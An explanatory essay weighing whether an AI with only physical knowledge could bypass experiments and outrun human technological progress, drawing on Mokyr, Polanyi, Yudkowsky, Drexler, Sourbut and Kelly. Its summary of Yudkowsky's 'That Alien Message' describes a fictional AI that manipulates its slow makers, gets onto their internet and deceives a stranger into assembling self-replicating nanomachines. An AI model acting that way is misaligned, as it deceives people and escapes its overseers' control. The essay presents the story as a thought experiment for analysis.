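# Could an AI that has only learned physics skip ahead of human technological progress?

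## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

People first built wheeled vehicles about 5,500 years ago and launched the first satellite in 1957. Whether an artificial intelligence could make the same progress much faster, mostly by thinking, depends on how much of technology follows from knowing the laws of nature and how much has to be learned by making things and watching them fail.

Suppose a people has just invented the wheel. They have fire, timber, draught animals and a little copper, and they ask an AI that knows every law of physics to put one of them into orbit. The AI is disembodied, meaning it has no senses or limbs of its own and acts only by producing text, code or designs.

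Part of the answer follows directly from physics. An object circling just above the surface of a planet with radius R and surface gravity g must move at √(gR), which for the Earth is about 7.9 kilometres a second. A rocket that starts with mass m₀, ends with mass m₁ and expels its exhaust backwards at speed u gains a speed of u × ln(m₀/m₁). With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, near what kerosene and liquid oxygen give, the rocket must weigh about fourteen times as much full as empty to reach that speed. Propellant then makes up about 93 per cent of the launch mass, and air resistance and the climb against gravity raise that share.

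Even this short calculation uses the planet's size and the strength of its gravity, which are facts about one place and can't be derived from the laws of physics. Somebody has to measure them by comparing noon shadows in two distant towns and timing a pendulum. After that, the people still need kerosene, liquid oxygen, a tank and a pump. They also need ore, and they can't use the equations to work out which nearby hills contain it.

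### Which AI, starting where, to build what

The answer depends largely on which kind of AI is meant, and people who disagree often have different kinds in mind. A *theory-only model* is an imagined AI that knows only mathematics and the laws of physics. A *text-trained model* has learned from what people have written and recorded, including engineering and trade literature. Today's large language models are the closest existing examples. A *model with access to experiments* can have people, robots or automated laboratories carry out tests and report the results.

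If the people ask for steel, the theory-only model could in principle calculate, from the behaviour of iron, carbon and oxygen atoms, that hot carbon pulls oxygen out of iron oxide and that a little carbon left in the iron hardens it. But its training included nothing about ore, clay or bellows, so it cannot identify the heavy red stone by the river as worth heating. The text-trained model can describe the stone, the furnace and how to make pig iron less brittle by blowing air through the melt to burn off carbon. It can only estimate from similar cases whether this particular stone will give good metal, because phosphorus in the ore makes iron crack in the cold and a smith cannot see phosphorus. The model with access to experiments has the smiths smelt a batch, bend a bar and describe the break, and uses their description to adjust the recipe.

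Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, make similar distinctions for real systems. They sort knowledge by how a language model can get it: answering straight from its training, reasoning step by step, looking up a document, asking an expert who has never written the thing down, or running a new experiment. A text-trained model working alone can do the first three, but it can't get knowledge that experts haven't written down or that nobody has tested yet. A theory-only model can reason from its laws but has no documents to look things up in.

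The starting point matters as much. An AI could start with today's industry or from a *bare start*, where no industry exists and people must first make every tool. Suppose it has a sound drawing of the pump that forces propellant into a rocket engine. With today's industry, it can send the drawing to a machine shop, order the alloy and wait for delivery. From a bare start, the drawing is useless for a long time. To machine the pump's shaft accurately, people need a lathe. To build the lathe, they need straight iron bars and an even screw thread. Making the iron requires furnaces and charcoal, and the people making charcoal need others to grow their food.

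According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for general readers, Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter designs were never built because brilliant ideas also need practical, technical and commercial knowledge. The paper also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that lasting growth began in Britain because it had many artisans and engineers who could understand a design and turn it into a product.

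Reproducing known technology is also different from going beyond it. cpwalker recounts in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that in 2020, engineers at Toyota's North American research laboratory found that the solid electrolytes in their batteries were failing because pores formed at an internal boundary and set off cracks that existing theoretical models had not predicted. Academic partners at Vanderbilt University then revised the theory. A text-trained model asked in 2019 for an ordinary lithium battery could have drawn on a large literature, but if asked for a durable solid-state battery, it would have relied on the same incomplete theory.

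This last difference nearly disappears for a theory-only model. Its training data doesn't describe any devices, so it would have to invent the wheelbarrow as well as the fusion reactor, though the wheelbarrow would be easier.

Two people may both be right if one says that an AI could design a working rocket this year and the other says that it could not get a Bronze Age village into orbit within a lifetime, because they assume different starting points. The first assumes a model trained on text, existing factories and a known machine, while the second assumes an AI that starts with none of these.

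### Knowledge of nature and knowledge of technique

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds, and his terms help describe what the villagers lack. This work on how science and technique contribute to each other earned him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr 2002), a paper that overlaps with the book, defines the two kinds. *Propositional knowledge* describes and catalogues natural phenomena and the relations between them, and it can be right or wrong. *Prescriptive knowledge* consists of instructions that someone can carry out, like the recipes in a cookbook or an engineering manual, and these can work or fail. The fact that water boils when heated is propositional knowledge. Instructions for making a cup of tea are prescriptive, and a child can learn them without learning anything about boiling.

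Propositional knowledge in this sense is much broader than science. Mokyr includes the direction of the trade winds, the slipperiness of oil and the response of crops to fertiliser. A theory-only model would hold only a small part of this knowledge, because it would have the laws of physics but not the facts about what the world happens to contain.

Each technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. At the least, a society knows that the technique works. The wider the base, the better people understand why it works, and the more easily they can improve it, make it cheaper or adapt it to new conditions. Mokyr argues that bursts of invention before 1800 petered out because techniques had narrow bases. An AI with perfect physics would help most here, because it could quickly tell smiths, potters and brewers why their methods work and spare them many dead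 ends. The Nobel background paper mentions two dead ends that people put much effort into, perpetual motion machines and making gold by alchemy.

Mokyr writes that propositional knowledge, such as physics, "cannot rule in any techniques, but it can rule out a lot". A technique's form also depends on prices, the surroundings and what other techniques are available. Sometimes only the idea is missing. The wheelbarrow and barbed wire were feasible long before they appeared, and Mokyr supposes that nobody had thought of them. An AI could quickly supply inventions like these. Other inventions are harder to pass on, because the knowledge needed to invent a technique differs from the competence needed to carry it out. Mokyr holds that nobody can normally write a complete set of instructions, because following them takes knowledge that practitioners have not written down.

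The two kinds of knowledge have also grown by turns, with science leading to new technology and technology to new science. *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr's Nobel lecture (2025), traces one example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump, and this work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707 and the large beam engines of the nineteenth century. Technology helped science just as much. Telescopes, better microscopes and X-ray crystallography each made possible science that nobody could have done without them. An AI that begins with the finished laws of physics already has the scientific half of this exchange. It would not need a vacuum pump to discover air pressure, but the villagers would still have to build one before they could use a vacuum.

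### What people know and cannot say

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell".

Riding a bicycle is the standard example. A cyclist who starts to tip to the left steers to the left, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule that, at speed v and angle of imbalance a, the radius r of the curve should be proportional to v²/a. School physics is enough to derive it. Following a curve of radius r takes a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and gravity pulls a slightly tilted rider over with an effect of about g × a. The two balance when r = v²/(g × a). For a lean of three degrees at 5 metres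 a second, the radius is a little under 50 metres.

A theory-only model could produce this rule for any two-wheeled vehicle described to it, but a beginner who memorized the rule would still fall off. Most cyclists have never come across it, and some can ride despite having quite mistaken beliefs about how they balance.

People do teach each other to ride a bicycle, but Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that the teacher's words always leave a gap. The pupil closes it by trying until it works, and in doing so learns something the teacher could not have said. Similarly, a textbook's list of a disease's symptoms is of no use to medical students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi concedes that some of this knowledge can be identified later. A motion study may identify muscular movements that a skilled person makes without noticing, but learning those movements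 one by one does not teach anyone how to combine them.

The term covers two different obstacles. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down, and an AI could get it by asking the right person. Other know-how is impossible for the expert to put into words, so the people at the furnace would have to practise, though the AI's advice might shorten the practice. Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, but the villagers' case does not depend on that general claim about minds. The bicycle example concerns human learners. A machine with sensors and motors could apply the steering rule directly, many times a second, but a disembodied AI at a bare start has no such machine and has to rely on people to do the physical work.

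### What an experiment adds to a calculation

An AI that cannot build a system and observe it can try to calculate how the system would behave, which is called *simulation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works through a mathematical model step by step and approximates how the system changes.

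A simulation works out the consequences of what somebody put into the model, while an experiment can also reveal effects that nobody thought to include. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted noticed during a lecture that an electric current moved a nearby compass needle. A simulation based on the accepted theory of 1819 would have shown the needle staying still, however fast the computer, because that theory contained no link between currents and magnets.

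An AI that knew every law of physics would have expected the needle to move. It would still miss more ordinary things, such as phosphorus in a particular ore, damp in a particular mould, or an effect that follows from the laws but only through a calculation too long to finish.

Philosophers disagree about how much experiments and simulations differ. Mary Morgan argued that experiments support stronger conclusions because their objects are "made of the same stuff as the real world". Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, denies that this holds as a general rule. Simulations often surprise the people who run them, since nobody can see all the consequences of a set of equations in advance, and researchers do not always write the whole model themselves. In some fields, simulations are better than experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the solar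 system, where a good simulation represents the planets' orbits more accurately than any experiment might. Parke acknowledges that people know how to build good simulations because of earlier observation and experiment. She thinks it is sensible, for now, to trust a trial over a computer model when studying a new combination of drugs in the human body.

John von Neumann, an early advocate of using computers in physics, noted that physicists carried out many difficult experiments only to obtain facts they should in principle have been able to derive from theory. Good enough calculation could replace those experiments, but not the ones that reveal something missing from the model. Experimenters often can't tell beforehand which kind they are running.

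### Three answers

There are three views on how far an AI could get. The first is that reasoning could replace most experiments, because a mind far better than any human one would learn from a few observations what took people centuries of trial and error. The second, which *You can't skip exploration* argues for, is that even the fastest and best-informed reasoner would have to experiment to discover anything new, though it might choose its experiments better. The third is that progress would speed up, but only as fast as laboratories and factories allow. An example is the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which cpwalker summarises as 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, with the speed of the physical world as one of the limits.

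## The view that reasoning could replace most experiments

Proponents of this view think that observations contain far more information than anyone has extracted from them. When a bar of iron snaps and the break shows large bright grains, a village smith learns that the bar was bad. A much better reasoner might learn from the same break what was in the ore and how to change the next batch. If most observations are like this, technology developed slowly in large part because people thought slowly, and an AI could avoid that delay.

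The best-known case for this view is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long written about the dangers of AI.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Starting one night, one star each second becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars lie at very different distances, yet the changes appear evenly timed from Earth, though not from telescopes elsewhere in space. Researchers record each change as a bit, with one value for brighter and the other for dimmer.

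They soon notice that the second run of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, and that each run falls naturally into four groups of eight. After almost five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message starts approximately repeating. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the bits seem to form a grid with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. Many people guess that the grid is a picture and that the four groups are colours, sent by creatures that see four primary colours where humans see three. But cells resemble their neighbours along a row more than their neighbours in the next row, which is odd for a flat picture on an even grid. The stars stop after about seven weeks, when the grid has 256 rows and 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

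After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another. In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Researchers check that they have not just fitted a theory to the details by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and asking for a model that predicts the other 224. The students come up with the same two theories and cannot improve on them.

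A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and that the grid looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. By comparing the two grids, physicists can work out velocities and guess at forces. The third grid, another ten years later, lets them calculate accelerations, and they have to revise their equations heavily. They learn little from the fourth, and the next three look almost exactly as they expected. By then they have received about 29 million bits, less than four megabytes, and know much of the physics of a universe they have never seen.

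Yudkowsky then has the humans stand for a fast AI and the senders for its makers. The senders live in that other universe, run ours as a simulation, and are slow and not very bright. The humans learn the senders' psychology and talk their way onto the senders' internet. They read the physics papers there, solve that universe's version of protein folding and send orders to laboratories. They pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials, and the mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better ones. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, so the ten years between two frames last about five thousandths of a second for the senders.

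The ending is less extreme than the opening, because the humans rely on the senders' published experiments and laboratories, and on somebody to mix the vials, to build anything. They start with another civilisation's industry and literature, so they are closer to a text-trained model with access to experiments than to an AI advising a village.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Three frames are the fewest that can show an acceleration. He does not claim that it would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory at that point. The blogger titotal has disputed that it would even be considering general relativity by then.

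### How much one bit can tell

Humans in the story still fall far short of what Yudkowsky regards as the theoretical limit, *Solomonoff induction*. This idealised prediction method uses every computable hypothesis, each written as a program that outputs a complete prediction of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simpler explanations start with more. When a new bit of data arrives, the method discards every program that predicted the wrong value and scales up the weights of the rest. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the programs that predict each value.

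Nobody can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever print anything. Yudkowsky uses the method as an upper limit on how much a mind with unlimited computing power could learn from what it sees.

Even that mind cannot expect one bit to remove more than half of the probability held by the surviving programs. Suppose those programs give a probability p that the next bit is a 1. If it is a 1, the programs that predicted 0 drop out, which removes a share 1 − p of the probability. If it is a 0, a share p is removed. The expected loss is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, where it equals one half. A single bit can remove much more than half, but only when the programs had given it a low probability.

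The same reasoning applies to choosing experiments. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities p and q, learning the answer gives an average of −p log₂ p − q log₂ q bits of information. *Less Evidence is Better*, a University of Pittsburgh web page, explains that this average is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely. A test that smiths expect to succeed 99 times in 100 gives them only about 0.08 bits on average. An AI that chose tests with equally likely outcomes could therefore learn much more from each one.

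Picking one hypothesis out of many takes a definite amount of evidence. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that singling out the right hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Even a test that wrongly passes only one false hypothesis in a million would leave about a hundred candidates.

The claim about the webcam depends on a similar calculation. If a program for the laws of physics fits in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, Solomonoff induction would give it a starting weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and roughly 8,000 bits of relevant evidence could make it a leading candidate. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, more than 900 times that amount.

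Not all of those bits are evidence about the laws. Yudkowsky himself notes that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it is uncorrelated. In a picture of a lawn, most pixels nearly repeat their neighbours, and much of the remaining information concerns the positions of particular blades of grass and random noise in the camera. If two theories predict the same lawn at this resolution, only their simplicity can be a reason to prefer one. The calculation is a reply to the objection that one frame is too small to identify the laws of physics, but whether a real frame does identify them depends on what it shows.

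The sum also leaves out local facts, such as which hill has copper in it. In principle, Solomonoff induction could use even the faintest correlation between the lawn and the hill, by running through all the simple universes that contain such a lawn. A real AI has limited computing power, so it would do better to send someone to check the hill.

Yudkowsky does not expect any real mind, even a superintelligence, to get near the ceiling, but he does not trust himself to say that none ever will. He would bet money on it at moderate odds if there were a way to judge the bet. He is confident, however, that the gap between human reasoning and the ceiling leaves room for minds far better than ours.

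### Einstein as evidence

The story is fiction, so supporters of the view also need real cases, and they use Einstein most often. When a journalist asked what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. He argues that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to pick the right equations out of so many possible ones, and that it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory but too little to be confident in it.

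The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists think they are right and turn out to be wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been lucky. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of objection in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), arguing that luck alone cannot explain the result because there are too many possible theories and Einstein succeeded several times in a row.

According to Yudkowsky, Einstein found his evidence in laws physicists already knew. People shut in a room can't tell how fast the room is moving, so Einstein looked for physics in which absolute speed has no meaning. This gave him special relativity. He then tried to remove absolute acceleration too. Experiments had always found that an object's resistance to being pushed matches its weight, and he took this as a sign that gravity is a form of inertia. An orbiting planet would then be following the straightest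 path through curved space and time. Yudkowsky believes Einstein used the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit only at the end, as a check.

This case suggests that the laws of physics resemble each other closely enough for a good reasoner to infer an unknown law from known ones. That would help an AI looking for new physics more than it would help the villagers, who need local facts that are much harder to infer from general principles. Yudkowsky also warns that history books record the theorists who got to the truth first with the least data and tend to leave out those who tried the same thing and failed. He advises people to collect all the evidence they can unless experiments are very costly or dangerous.

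### Whether practice adds anything to understanding

Engineers could accept everything above and still say that making things, unlike finding laws, takes practice to do well. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, argues against this in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. Ruthenis describes a rule of thumb as a record that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. If so, anyone who fully knows the environment and the goal has all the information needed to work out the rule. On this view, trials are useful because they reveal how the environment works, so they add nothing once somebody knows that.

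Ruthenis gives the example of noughts and crosses. Adults who had forgotten the game and heard the rules again would immediately see that the centre is a good opening move, without first playing a few hundred random games. Ruthenis offers two reasons why people still believe so strongly in learning through practice. Practice is often the easiest way to find out how something works, and human brains are much better at quick habits than at deliberate reasoning, which is too slow to help in a fist fight. A superintelligence would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to succeed at the first attempt in fields where it has no experience, perhaps including nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules).

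Polanyi's bicycle fits this argument quite well, since a machine could steer by the rule without practising. Chess fits it less well. Its rules fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, but no computer can work them all out. The strongest programs became strong by playing millions of games against themselves, which is still practice, even though it doesn't involve the physical world. A machine can therefore have enough information to compute a skill but not enough computing power to do it.

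One commenter argued that nobody can calculate a large system from the basic laws of physics in a reasonable time, so engineers use simpler approximate models and need experiments to find ones that work. Newton's mechanics works for planets, but no equally simple model exists for rocket engines.

Another commenter complained that Ruthenis had attacked a position few people hold, since those who insist on experience also use theory and only want some contact with reality. The commenter also pointed out that the essay names no major engineering breakthrough achieved without trials. Ruthenis replied that engineers could build a rocket that works the first time without testing full-size prototypes. They could learn what they need from small experiments, including experiments on things other than rockets. According to Ruthenis, engineers rarely work this way because it usually costs far too much.

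The reply does not supply the missing example, but the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 comes close. It had never had a full-scale test. Its designers were confident because they had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and had fired the bomb's gun mechanism many times without a nuclear charge. This supports what Ruthenis says about small and indirect experiments, but it is weak evidence for doing without experiments, since the project needed a great many of them, along with enormous factories to separate the uranium.

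The two sides are by this stage closer than the essay's title suggests. Ruthenis accepts that an AI must somehow learn how its environment works, but thinks existing data may reveal more than people have noticed, as it did for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. One critic insisted that no intelligence could master an unfamiliar pinball table from a photograph, but agreed that an AI would need far fewer games than a human. The critic described the remaining dispute as whether an AI could do 500 years of research in five weeks or would need fifty years.

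### Designing ahead of the tools

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has a more cautious method, which he calls exploratory engineering. He set it out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and used it at length in *Nanosystems* (1992). The designer chooses a device that nobody can yet make and asks whether established science implies that it would work. According to Nanowerk (2013), one of the main rules is to leave out any physical effect that scientists do not understand well. A designer who follows this rule faces fewer surprises and can allow generous margins for those that remain.

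Some questions are easy to settle by reasoning. Nanotechnology Now, summarising an appendix to *Nanosystems*, gives the example of devices that would break the second law of thermodynamics, all of which a designer can reject at once. Mokyr's remark that theory rules out more than it rules in applies here too, but Drexler also wants to show that some untested designs would work.

Drexler uses spaceflight as a precedent. *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (Futurismic, 2009) quotes him recalling that in the early twentieth century nobody had the skills or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure. Decades before anyone did it, those who studied the question were confident, and right, that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

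*Nanosystems* applies the method to a factory that builds objects from molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe the design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A liquid containing small organic molecules flows in, and a mechanism sorts and orients the molecules. Ten stages of machinery, each larger than the one before, then join small parts into bigger ones. The factory would take roughly an hour to make a product weighing about a kilogram and measuring some 20 centimetres across. In line with this view, the chapter *Looking Forward*, on the Foresight Institute's website, says that people could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology with the science of forty years earlier, though they could not have built it.

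Nobody has built Drexler's factory. The physicist Richard Jones, a long-standing critic, writes in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors that would quickly discredit it, and that its proposals do not obviously break any physical law. His doubts are about how hard it would be to make them work. Even when a design passes every theoretical check, it can still be unclear whether anyone can get from present tools to the finished machine.

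Freitas and Merkle discuss a blunter objection, that even a complete and correct design does not speed anything up if the tools for building it do not exist. They disagree because they think a complicated machine needs a plan. Scientists have made discoveries by accident, but no engineer has built a Saturn V that way. An AI could give the villagers a sound rocket design on the first day, and they could see from it which tools to work towards, but they could not build the rocket until they had those tools. The engineers in Drexler's example lived in an industrial society, and the first satellite was still about half a century away.

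Forecasters could use the same method to study AI itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests picking a specific technology, such as a self-copying space probe, and stating exactly what the AIs can do, how many there are and what machinery they control. Researchers would then estimate how long those AIs would need. This would force people who disagree about experiments to say which ones they think the AIs must run.

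### Trading thought for experiments

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use Einstein as an example of how much a clever person can deduce from very few observations. A page in the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, begins by conceding that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes. The hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

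But they think the comparison is too gloomy, because thinking can often shorten an experiment, though it can't shorten the shopper's hour in the shop. An AI might notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could also run many rough tests side by side. If each gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 25 of them is right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help when all the tests share a flaw. For example, 25 small crucibles may all cool faster than a full-sized furnace, and the smiths would then get the same wrong result from each.

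Other suggestions involve changing the equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Yudkowsky and Soares even imagine bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that the AI would not have to wait for human technicians. They cite the Human Genome Project as a real example of people removing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost 3 billion dollars. It finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget, after researchers used better methods and machines to map most of the genome in the last two years.

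They also compare software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they release software that only partly works and fix it later. Engineers cannot repair a probe on its way to Saturn, so they plan for much longer and include instruments that can run experiments nobody has planned yet. People already replace trials with thought when trials are slow or mistakes are hard to fix, and for a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a human, nearly every trial would be slow.

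Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for the eclipse did not delay real progress on general relativity, because careful physicists could already tell that the theory was right from its explanation of Mercury's orbit. They write that the eclipse measurements agreed precisely with Einstein, but in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the measurements were too imprecise to be a reliable test and had favoured the theory largely by luck. If he was right in 2008, the case for trusting the theory in 1919 depended even more on reasoning from older data.

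Their last suggestion is to skip a test by building something that works whichever way the answer turns out. The engineers who built the first GPS satellites provided for two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without. This was easy because there were only two possibilities and the engineers knew both in advance. Covering ten guesses about an unfamiliar alloy could mean building ten engines, and none would help if the alloy behaved in an eleventh way that nobody had thought of.

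## The view that contact with the world cannot be skipped

People who hold this view think technology is full of surprises that a better mind would encounter too. For example, smiths would discover that an alloy behaved in an unexpected way by melting some and seeing what happened.

Suppose two hills near the village contain red ore that looks the same, but only one of the ores is high in phosphorus. The AI has the same description of both, so it has no reason to recommend different recipes. If the ores need different recipes, one batch will fail. A cleverer AI with the same description would do no better. On this view, somebody has to run a test whose result depends on the phosphorus, such as smelting a little ore and bending the bar.

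### Learning what to try

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI development and governance, makes a fuller argument in *You can't skip exploration*. Sourbut describes research as trying things to gain information, where people act, observe the results, improve their understanding of the world and use it to choose what to do next. They can speed this up by running more experiments, learning more from each result, or choosing more informative experiments.

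Choosing experiments well depends on what researchers call taste, a feel for which ones are worth running. Sourbut's central claim is that people acquire taste from earlier experiments. Young animals and children have an instinct for play, which teaches them to control their bodies, but nobody is born with an instinct for testing a new material. Some general habits, such as keeping an open mind, carry over between fields, but experts who move to a new field almost always have to get to know it before they contribute much.

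Better reasoning would therefore bring results sooner by improving the choice of experiments, but it would not replace the experiments. Sourbut also tentatively suspects that extra thinking about an experiment quickly becomes less useful until new results come in. If so, an AI that did a year's worth of thinking between two smelts would do most of its useful thinking early on.

A text-trained model could pick up some taste from textbooks, laboratory notes and interviews. Sourbut expects this to help only up to a point, since taste goes out of date as a field moves on to unfamiliar problems. But copies of an AI could share everything they observed, and together they might build up more experience than any human researcher. Current systems still seem to be some way behind human researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that when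 they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Poor taste is one of several possible reasons.

Sourbut's evidence about taste comes from people, who rely on taste partly because they cannot calculate how informative every possible experiment would be. An AI could sometimes calculate this, but it would first need probabilities for the possible results, and good probabilities usually come from experience with similar materials.

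In a comment on a Cosmos Institute essay about AI and scientific breakthroughs, Sourbut complains that the essay confuses missing tacit knowledge with the need for experiments. If a smith can judge a furnace by the colour of its flame, the knowledge exists, and an AI might get it by having someone film the flame while the smith works. But if nobody has ever smelted a particular ore, the AI would still need experiments to learn how, even with a complete record of every craft.

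Another commenter on the essay used the need for trials to explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. In both fields, an AI can try something, fail and try again on a computer, by running code or submitting a proof to a checking program. According to the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, an AI recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. A failed proof wastes only a little computing time, rather than the day's work and heap of charcoal that the villagers lose in a failed smelt.

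### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues against it in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. The post responds to a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story, with working nanotechnology within days.

Kelly replies that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the biology ever published, because nobody has yet done the necessary experiments. He also thinks no AI could design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Even physicists a thousand times smarter, he says, would learn nothing new about particle physics without a collider.

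This last claim is too strong. In 1964 theorists predicted the particle now known as the Higgs boson, and experimenters found it only in 2012. But the theory did not determine the particle's mass, so physicists had to measure it, and they found it to be about 133 times the mass of a proton.

Kelly may also be wrong about biology, because he cannot know that the answer is not already in the published literature. AlphaFold later succeeded with existing data, although laboratories had spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and generate questions no human would ask. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later post on The Technium, he adds that persistent people who repeat an experiment until it works sometimes beat the smartest ones. That is a weaker argument against AI, which can persist with very little effort.

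### Error that no reasoner can remove

Even complete knowledge of how a system works is sometimes not enough to predict what it will do. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the term "irreducible error" for the error that comes from randomness in the system itself. They think people already perform close to the limit this error sets in many tasks, so AI will rarely outperform them by as much as it does in chess.

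Suppose the yield of a smelt is f(x) plus random variation with variance σ², where x stands for everything the smiths control. If the AI predicts g(x), its average squared error is (f(x) − g(x))² + σ². Better reasoning can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second. Similarly, the best possible forecast for an event with a 70 per cent chance of happening is 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

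Smith discusses a related limit, chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting the future. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

However, what counts as random depends on what people measure. For example, the effects of damp charcoal look like bad luck if nobody weighs the charcoal. Smith also suggests that some processes may follow patterns too complicated for people to grasp but which an AI could still use. Nobody can therefore tell from theory alone how close people are to the limit.

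Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. AI has caught up quickly since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison all date from a single exercise in 2024.

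It is less clear whether AI has surpassed people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their prediction about forecasting as already false or soon to be. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) believes the founders of forecasting companies who told him about huge profits, including one who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. But Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they started from. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who changed his mind about AI this year, attributes its success mainly to speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. AI would tie with the best people if forecasting had a ceiling, but it would also tie with them for a while if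 it were on its way to surpassing them.

Unlike election forecasters, the villagers can repeat a smelt and average the results. If identical smelts vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average of n smelts has a standard error of 3/√n points, so nine smelts reduce it to one point. The AI can't reduce this error by thinking harder, though it might find a steadier way to run the furnace.

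### When engineers know the laws and test anyway

In the first half of the nineteenth century, physicists wrote down the equations for airflow. But when designers needed propellers for aeroplanes, nobody could solve those equations for a turning propeller. Walter Vincenti, a Stanford aeronautical engineer who became a historian, made this problem one of the five case studies in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

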